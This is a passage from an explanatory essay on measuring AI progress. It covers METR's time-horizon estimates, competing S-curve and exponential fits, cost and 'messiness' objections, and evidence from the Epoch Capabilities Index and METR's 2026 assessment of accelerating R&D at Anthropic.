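Someone who wants to delegate work may need a success rate well above 50%. METR obtains the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives

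*h*₈₀ = *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with every 207 days for the 50% horizons. In more recent estimates, the 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter. The two measures rank models differently. For example, Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the two models' intervals overlap on both measures.

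The 80% horizon is not independent evidence for the trend, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and reduce the 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. METR also can't measure much higher reliability. A 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score more than 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

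### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025).

Their simplest alternative is a single S-curve. Its midpoint, where growth in hours per year starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, so it had already passed. They also built a model with two components,

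*h* = γ₁*b*(1 + γ₂*r*).

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, which comes from its size and training data, and *r* is the quality of the model's reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

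In the model, successive technologies can together look like a single exponential. As one levels off, the next is in its steep phase, and because their effects multiply, the total keeps growing. Scaling up base models would have driven growth first and reasoning later, and the trend would then need another breakthrough of similar size to continue. Ge and colleagues also proved a version of this result for any number of S-curves with equal slopes and evenly spaced midpoints. In that version, proportional growth slows each time another component passes its midpoint. The time horizon grew proportionally faster after 2024, so the simplified version does not describe it well. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning enters partway through.

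The main statistical evidence for the S-curve is its mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve by construction, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the error in the horizon's logarithm. An error of 10% in GPT-5's 138 minutes adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while getting GPT-2's two seconds wrong by a factor of ten adds almost nothing. The S-curve can therefore fit most of the record before 2024 badly with little effect on its score, and a rough reconstruction suggests that it does. A curve with this midpoint, a ceiling of 200 minutes and the correct value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give the first GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, but METR estimated more than five minutes.

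Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

Later models provide a better test of the single S-curve, and it fails. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which for this curve is June 2025. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that date, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling should be around 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 and the early version of Mythos Preview had horizons of about 12 and 17 hours, and even the lower ends of their intervals, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, are well above that. METR's revised tasks explain some of the difference, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as the revision raised GPT-5's estimate, would bring it only to 5.2 hours, still below both intervals.

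The two-component model predicted a plateau only after mid-2026, so the evidence against it is newer and weaker. By June 2026, both components would have reached at least half of their maximum. Since the horizon is their product, it could never exceed four times its June 2026 level. METR's seven-month trend, which the model matched until then, puts that level at about six hours, so the model's limit is around 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is well above that. This result comes from a new set of tasks, but it shows no sign of the predicted plateau.

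The seven-month exponential also failed, because its forecasts were far too low for the models of 2026. Ge and colleagues were right that a close fit to past data does not guarantee a good forecast, though both their curves erred in the wrong direction.

### Why early data cannot fix an S-curve's ceiling

These failures do not rule out a higher ceiling. An S-curve with ceiling *K*, growth rate *r* and midpoint *m* has the formula

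*h*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

*h*(*t*) ≈ *K*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*).

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is nearly exponential. Early data can determine the growth rate *r* and the product *K*e^(−*rm*), but not the ceiling *K* and the midpoint *m* separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/*r*, which is one doubling time, leaves the product unchanged. A forecaster with only early data can therefore double the ceiling ten times, to about a thousand times its original height, and the curve will fit just as well if the midpoint moves ten doubling times later.

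The table compares two S-curves with an exponential. All three start from about one hour and initially double every four months.

| Month | Ceiling of 32 hours | Ceiling of 320 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 16 | 29 | 32 |
| 24 | 21 | 53 | 64 |
| 36 | 30 | 197 | 512 |

After a year, the curve with the lowest ceiling is only 20% below the exponential, while METR's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Errors common to all models matter less here because they shift every point together, but errors that differ between models can easily hide a 20% gap. The curve with the lowest ceiling doesn't fall to half the exponential until its midpoint in month 20, when the curve with the higher ceiling is still only 9% below.

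METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it sees no slowdown in the data, and because small differences in the early part of the curve would give "wildly different asymptotes". *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to the January 2026 data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The time horizon may also have no upper limit. METR writes in its note on limitations that an AI system that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Reaching that level would require growth to become faster than exponential at some stage. METR has little data on when or how sharply that might happen. In one forecasting model, changing a single assumption about this shift moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

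### Whether rising costs paid for longer tasks

A model can often do better on a difficult task by generating more text, trying more approaches or checking its work more often, all of which cost money. If longer horizons depended on ever higher spending per task, part of the recent growth would have to stop once AI cost more than the people it was supposed to replace.

The philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to divide the cost of running a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. Spending more on the same model brings diminishing returns, so the hourly cost is highest near the limit of the model's ability. Ord concludes that hourly costs at the frontier appear to have been rising, and that for some models they had come close to human wages. If so, models would be able to do long tasks some time before it was economical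 to use them.

In a reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has grown mainly because the tasks are longer, and that AI has not become more expensive relative to the human work it replaces. The cost of completing a task of a given length also falls quickly once models can do it.

An example with invented prices shows how the two positions differ. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $10. If a later model completes a 40-hour task at the same hourly cost, the bill rises to $400, which is 40 times as much as before but still a tenth of the $4,000 a person would cost. If the hourly cost instead rises in proportion to the horizon, it reaches $400, and the task costs $16,000. The bill rises exponentially in both cases, but only the second is unsustainable. In that case, the model costs as much as a person once its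 horizon reaches ten hours.

Finished work also costs more than a horizon at 50% success suggests. If failures are easy to detect and attempts are independent, a user pays for two attempts on average, plus checking. If a model always fails on some tasks, as GPT-5 did, repeated attempts on those tasks are wasted.

METR has since introduced a more direct measure of this, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a way to calculate when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. Efficiency can also improve between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 achieves similar performance with an average of 26% fewer computing steps, which would cut the cost by about a quarter at a constant price per step. This supports Redwood's point that the cost of a given level of performance falls, but it does not show what the longest tasks cost. A time horizon measured at a fixed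 fraction of the human wage would show how much of the recent trend depends on higher spending.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results of most of them. Real work often depends on knowledge of earlier decisions, involves other people and has no agreed test of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people still share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

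Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. A computer could score even the messier tasks, so this is limited evidence about ordinary jobs. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

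The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that when progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker when the work needs strategic judgement. The November update gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI ability and judged none of the designs useful.

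Tests on companies' own work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and no model met the standard expected of an employee.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger objection, using data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

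Part of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better. If the OpenAI figures use the times of staff who know the work, adjusting for this difference could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. If the horizon doubles every four months, a constant sevenfold gap would delay any given horizon by about 11 months but leave the growth rate unchanged.

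Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If so, the recent acceleration is partly confined to tasks that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues found similar growth rates on messy and clean tasks, which conflicts with Naam's argument, but their data ended in 2025. Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company.

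## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of pace in 2024

METR's time horizon comes from one collection of tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and also shows progress speeding up in 2024. The best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before the speed-up and about 15 afterwards. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on one slow year after the release of GPT-4, and it is disputed whether a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

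### Joining saturated and new tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues connect saturated tests to harder new ones through models that took both. They assume that a model's score follows the test-theory formula given earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between them: *C* − *D* is the log-odds of the score divided by α.

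In an invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 120, a new test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.15.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | not taken | 130 |
| Y | 95% | 18% | 140 |
| Z | not taken | 50% | 150 |

Model Y scored 95% on the old test, which puts its ability about 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 18% on the new test, which puts its ability about 10 points below that one's. The new test's difficulty is therefore about 150. Model Z scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also about 150, which is 20 points more than X's, although X and Z have no test in common. This kind of comparison is fragile when it depends on a score near 100%. If Y had scored 97% on the old test, the estimates for the new test and model Z would be three points higher. Such errors matter less when there are many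 overlapping tests.

The slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
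| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and a gain of 47 on ARC-AGI therefore count as the same ten-point improvement.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so the method does not build in any trend over time. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope gives the same predictions. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

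A single capability score for each model predicts most results fairly well. In the 2025 paper, this score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. But it doesn't capture some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

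### The first estimate of the change

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines that meet at a bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tries 5,000 dates for the bend and keeps the one that gives the smallest errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
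| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year equals a doubling every seven months, and 15.5 points a year equals a doubling every four months. Both are close to METR's own figures.

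The evidence for a bend was good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times and compared the bent line with a straight one, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the resamples on one criterion and in about 80% on the other.

This kind of search can also find bends that do not exist. Ho and colleagues tested a similar search on simulated data with moderate noise. It detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. On the real data available to them, it found a bend in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below their twofold threshold for an acceleration. Epoch AI also points out that a real acceleration might be gradual, which a single bend cannot represent.

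The bend in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The method may explain part of this gap. It requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump and will tend to put the bend before one. Lines fitted to Epoch AI's more recent scores put reasoning models about 5 points above other models in September 2024 and rising about 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

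### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

Epoch AI's follow-up study allowed for a jump and compared more kinds of curve. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
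| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for others | Can jump and change once |
| Line with an optional bend | Straight, or two joined lines | Can change once, without a jump |
| Logarithmic speed-up | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises |
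| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

For the time horizon, which is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential means doubling times that keep shrinking.

The researchers compared the curves by their errors in forecasting later models, repeating the forecasts as they added each observation to the data. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before running the comparison, they chose the errors over the six months after each forecast's data ended as their main measure.

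They also prepared the data in four ways, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One version used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew a line between successive records and compared the curves for each day along it. The precaution was useful because release habits changed a great deal over the period. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median leader since early 2024 has held first place for only about seven weeks.

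The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, regardless of how the researchers prepared the data. The two separate lines gave the best forecasts across all three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

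### Why several rising curves fit about as well

Epoch AI tested the ranking of curves by removing single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. For each individual measure, several curves with a rising rate performed about as well as the two lines. The study therefore provides much better evidence that progress sped up than evidence of the curve's shape.

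Six months is too short to distinguish these shapes. Suppose the index is now rising by 14 points a year. The table shows how much further it would rise if that rate stays constant, if the rate grows by 25% a year, and if the index follows a hyperbola whose rate starts at 14 points a year and initially grows by the same 25% a year.

| Time ahead | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
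| 6 months | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 year | 14.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| 3 years | 42 | 60 | 63 |
| 8 years | 112 | 311 | about 1,040 |

After six months, the curves differ by less than half a point, while the 90% interval for a leading model's score extends two or three points on either side. The hyperbola is almost the same as the exponential for the first three years, though it would reach infinity after nine.

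The two lines also rely on separating reasoning models from other models, a distinction that a forecaster in early 2024 could not have used because no reasoning models existed yet. The lines help describe what happened in 2024, but a future change of method could be just as hard to anticipate.

### The slow year after GPT-4

Epoch AI normally leaves models from before 2023 out of the index because few of them have enough benchmark scores. The April 2026 study added one earlier model, GPT-3.5, from March 2022. The baseline for the ECI therefore depends heavily on 2023, which was unusual because GPT-4, released in March of that year, was far ahead of its rivals and led the index for about a year.

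In Epoch AI's scores, the estimated rate of progress for models without reasoning training depends heavily on the starting date. The record among these models rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then by 11.1 points to 137.6 in February 2025. Epoch AI's line through all the records since GPT-4 rises by 6 points a year, but a line that starts in February 2024 rises by about 11. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, which is 2.3 times the first rate but only 1.3 times the second.

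Starting in February 2024 has the opposite fault, since that was the end of a lull. The later models in this group may also have benefited from methods or data developers created for reasoning models. Still, models without reasoning training were improving quickly in 2024, so reasoning training can't fully explain the change of pace.

Including the few scores from before GPT-4 also makes the baseline look faster. In Epoch AI's extended data, the record score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year. That is close to the recent rate, so the change in 2024 may partly have been a return to an earlier pace, as happened in speech recognition after 2010. But these early estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

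METR's record is more helpful here because it begins in 2019. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to late 2023 and has grown faster since, so the evidence for a speed-up does not rest only on a comparison with the lull after GPT-4. Together, the two measures support a real speed-up, but the index leaves its size uncertain.

### A one-time gain or a lasting faster path

If reasoning training caused much of the speed-up, how long the speed-up lasts depends on why that training helped. One argument is that it helped because developers scaled up reinforcement learning from a very small base. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of the compute used for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year and compute for the first stage grows fourfold, reinforcement learning catches up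 after two years. It then takes up half of the total and can grow only about as fast as the total.

On this account, the speed-up is a burst. Progress would return to its older rate once reinforcement learning had caught up, and might end up less than a year ahead of the earlier trend. The catch-up could already be well advanced. According to notes in Epoch AI's data, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as the first stage of training for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

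The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to improve models. Developers can keep adding new kinds of practice tasks and apply the training to better base models. They can also improve results by letting reasoning models use more computing power when they answer.

Supporters of this view can point to models' improvement in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields, it rose from about 5% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so Bengio and colleagues thought that more good techniques remained to be found and that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau.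 But scaling up a new technique from a small base would also produce gains without bigger training runs, so this evidence fits a one-time gain about equally well.

Trends in scores cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power to use while answering.

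### What the models since April 2026 add

Scores for newer models can be used to test whether the speed-up is fading. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. It predicts a record of about 161 in early June, and Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, a score of 162.5. For early September the line predicts about 164, and Epoch AI reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

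Both scores are slightly above the line, but within the usual uncertainty. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can move a score by about a point. The index shows neither a clear further acceleration nor a slowdown. If progress had returned to a rate of 6 points per year after March, the September record would have been between 161 and 162.

The prediction that the effect would amount to less than a year of progress has failed on this index. If models had kept gaining 6 points a year from September 2024, the record two years later would have been about 145. GPT-6 Astra was more than three years ahead of that trend, and about 14 months ahead of the trend of 11 points a year that starts in February 2024.

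The burst could still end later. Companies do not publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so that share may still be catching up. Slower growth in total compute, which looks likely around 2027 or 2028, would also limit it. But the pace has held for more than a year since Grok 4, which makes a quick return to the old rate less likely.

Progress may also have sped up less, or not at all, outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on these two areas, which companies deliberately set out to improve and where answers are easy to check. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks, but Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning as well.

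Even within these fields, the leading models have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is about five months of progress at the recent rate.

### Whether a point is always the same size

Comparing rates of progress assumes that a one-point gain means the same thing at every level. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has this property. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But a student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4. The scores rank the students but don't measure how far apart their abilities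 are.

The same improvement can look very different on two measures. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would be a larger gain than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, it was a gain of 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

The spacing between ECI scores comes from the logistic curve in the index's formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which Lewis says fitted the benchmark scores about equally well. Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly alter small gaps between models and leave the broad trend much the same.

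A larger concern is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models they currently have. Many benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. If the mix of tests shifted towards the particular strengths of reasoning models, the index would rise faster even if general ability did not. For example, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, a special strength that raises a model's score from 48% to 72% looks the same as a 5-point gain in general ability.

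Something similar may have happened to METR's measure. About a quarter of its tasks are very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that need many actions in a row. A small improvement on each action can greatly increase success on a long job. Lewis observes that the leading models' total score on METR's tasks started to rise faster after it passed about 25%, which is roughly the score for completing only the short tasks. If so, the two measures would agree because of a shared artefact, and their agreement would not independently confirm the change of pace.

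This explanation also fits the other two measures in Epoch AI's study. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, is a single benchmark, so it has no join between old and new tests, and it shows no speed-up. In the mathematics index, only one of the main benchmarks dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the others.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might be better at separating models, in which case the index could be handling them correctly and the acceleration it shows could be real. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the models tested on them scored near the ceiling. Lewis did not recalculate the index separately for older and newer benchmarks, partly because each half would have too little data.

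### Replies to the scale argument

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies with a comparison from Ho and colleagues. On their scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Impressions are also a weak standard, since people may judge the same improvement differently once they are used to it.

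A commenter on Lewis's article argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same progress in different units. If the log-odds of success rise steadily, the index rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, so the graphs can have different shapes without conflicting. This argument also strengthens Lewis's point that the two measures are not independent evidence.

Another commenter pointed out that choosing a temperature scale was not simple either, and that scientists judge a measure by how well it predicts outcomes they care about. By that standard, the ECI has done fairly well. A straight line through its scores predicted the records of mid-2026 to within about two points, although these were benchmark scores rather than results in ordinary work.

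Some conclusions depend only on how the models rank. In September 2024 o1-mini scored 136.6, and no model without reasoning training scored higher until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that lead, but a different mix of tests could, and the two models' intervals overlap. The claim that progress doubled in speed also depends on the distances between scores, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line.

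Using several scales would solve part of the problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides ability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales, as reference points outside the models. It estimates that by summer 2026 AI had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that moves the dates when AI overtakes people by months or years.

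A more direct check on Lewis's explanation would be to test models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks. The bend should disappear if the mix of tests caused it. The set would need some tasks that GPT-3.5 can solve and some that GPT-6 Astra fails, with similar kinds of tasks at every level of difficulty.

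## Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025

Epoch AI's index shows no clear further speed-up in 2026, but it relies mostly on models that outsiders can test, and AI companies have newer models that they have not released. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which uses internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because it was using AI to do its research. A speed-up with that cause could lead to further speed-ups, unlike a gain from a new training method.

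### The investigation and its redactions

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's account of the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for each kind of training, and past efficiency gains in training methods. Anthropic also shared staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR interviewed about 15 key staff, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases.

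In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

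The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

### An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, based on benchmarks the company chose. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

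METR also estimated, from all the evidence it saw, that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At 1.3 times, a year would bring the progress that used to take about 16 months, and at 3 times, the progress that used to take three years. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the central estimate. Some disagreed, having thought a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements usually get harder to find.

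Epoch AI found that progress across the field sped up at about the time the baseline begins. If METR is right, Anthropic's recent doubling came on top of that earlier speedup.

Including unreleased models raises the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a 1.7-times speed-up when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

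The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, but including the unreleased models changes which kind of trend best fits the data. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could fit a level shift, with a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and progress at the old rate before and after it. The unreleased models are too far above the old trend for a single step to explain, and fit a lasting change in slope better.

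### Whether Claude Mythos was a single jump

Mythos Preview had prompted debate about acceleration months before METR's assessment. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from a graph that Anthropic's index rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview in April. A gain that size had previously taken about six months. The estimated speed-up depended on where the trend was assumed to bend. If it bent at Opus 4.6, growth rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year; another choice of bend gave a 1.9-fold increase. Neither figure was reliable, because so few models came after the bend.

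Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring progress forward but could not continue at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Third, models might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case fast progress on such tasks should continue. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two the most plausible.

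In a passage that andsoitis shared on a copy of the forum Hacker News, Anthropic attributed the gain to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from the models of the time.

The later data are evidence against a single jump explaining all of the acceleration. If Mythos brought six months of progress in two, it put Anthropic four months ahead of its old trend. With ordinary progress for the rest of the year, Anthropic would have made 16 months of progress between October 2025 and October 2026. METR's figure is about 24 months, so the jump would account for about a third of the extra progress. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though an unusually large training run could still have contributed to Mythos.

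Public tests supported Todd's caution more than METR's data did. Todd had suggested watching whether Mythos reached a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success. METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version, with an interval extending up to 6.7 hours. Todd also suggested watching whether the next big releases were above the trend on the ECI. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only slightly above it.

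The catch-up explanation may still be partly right. A company that starts behind can temporarily improve faster than its rivals, even if the best available models improve at a constant rate. Epoch AI's index, which follows the leading model from any company, shows no doubling after October 2025. The two indices also use different benchmarks, and Todd guessed that Anthropic's has more programming and other multi-step tasks. METR's result is therefore good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about AI as a whole.

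### How much of the speed-up came from AI

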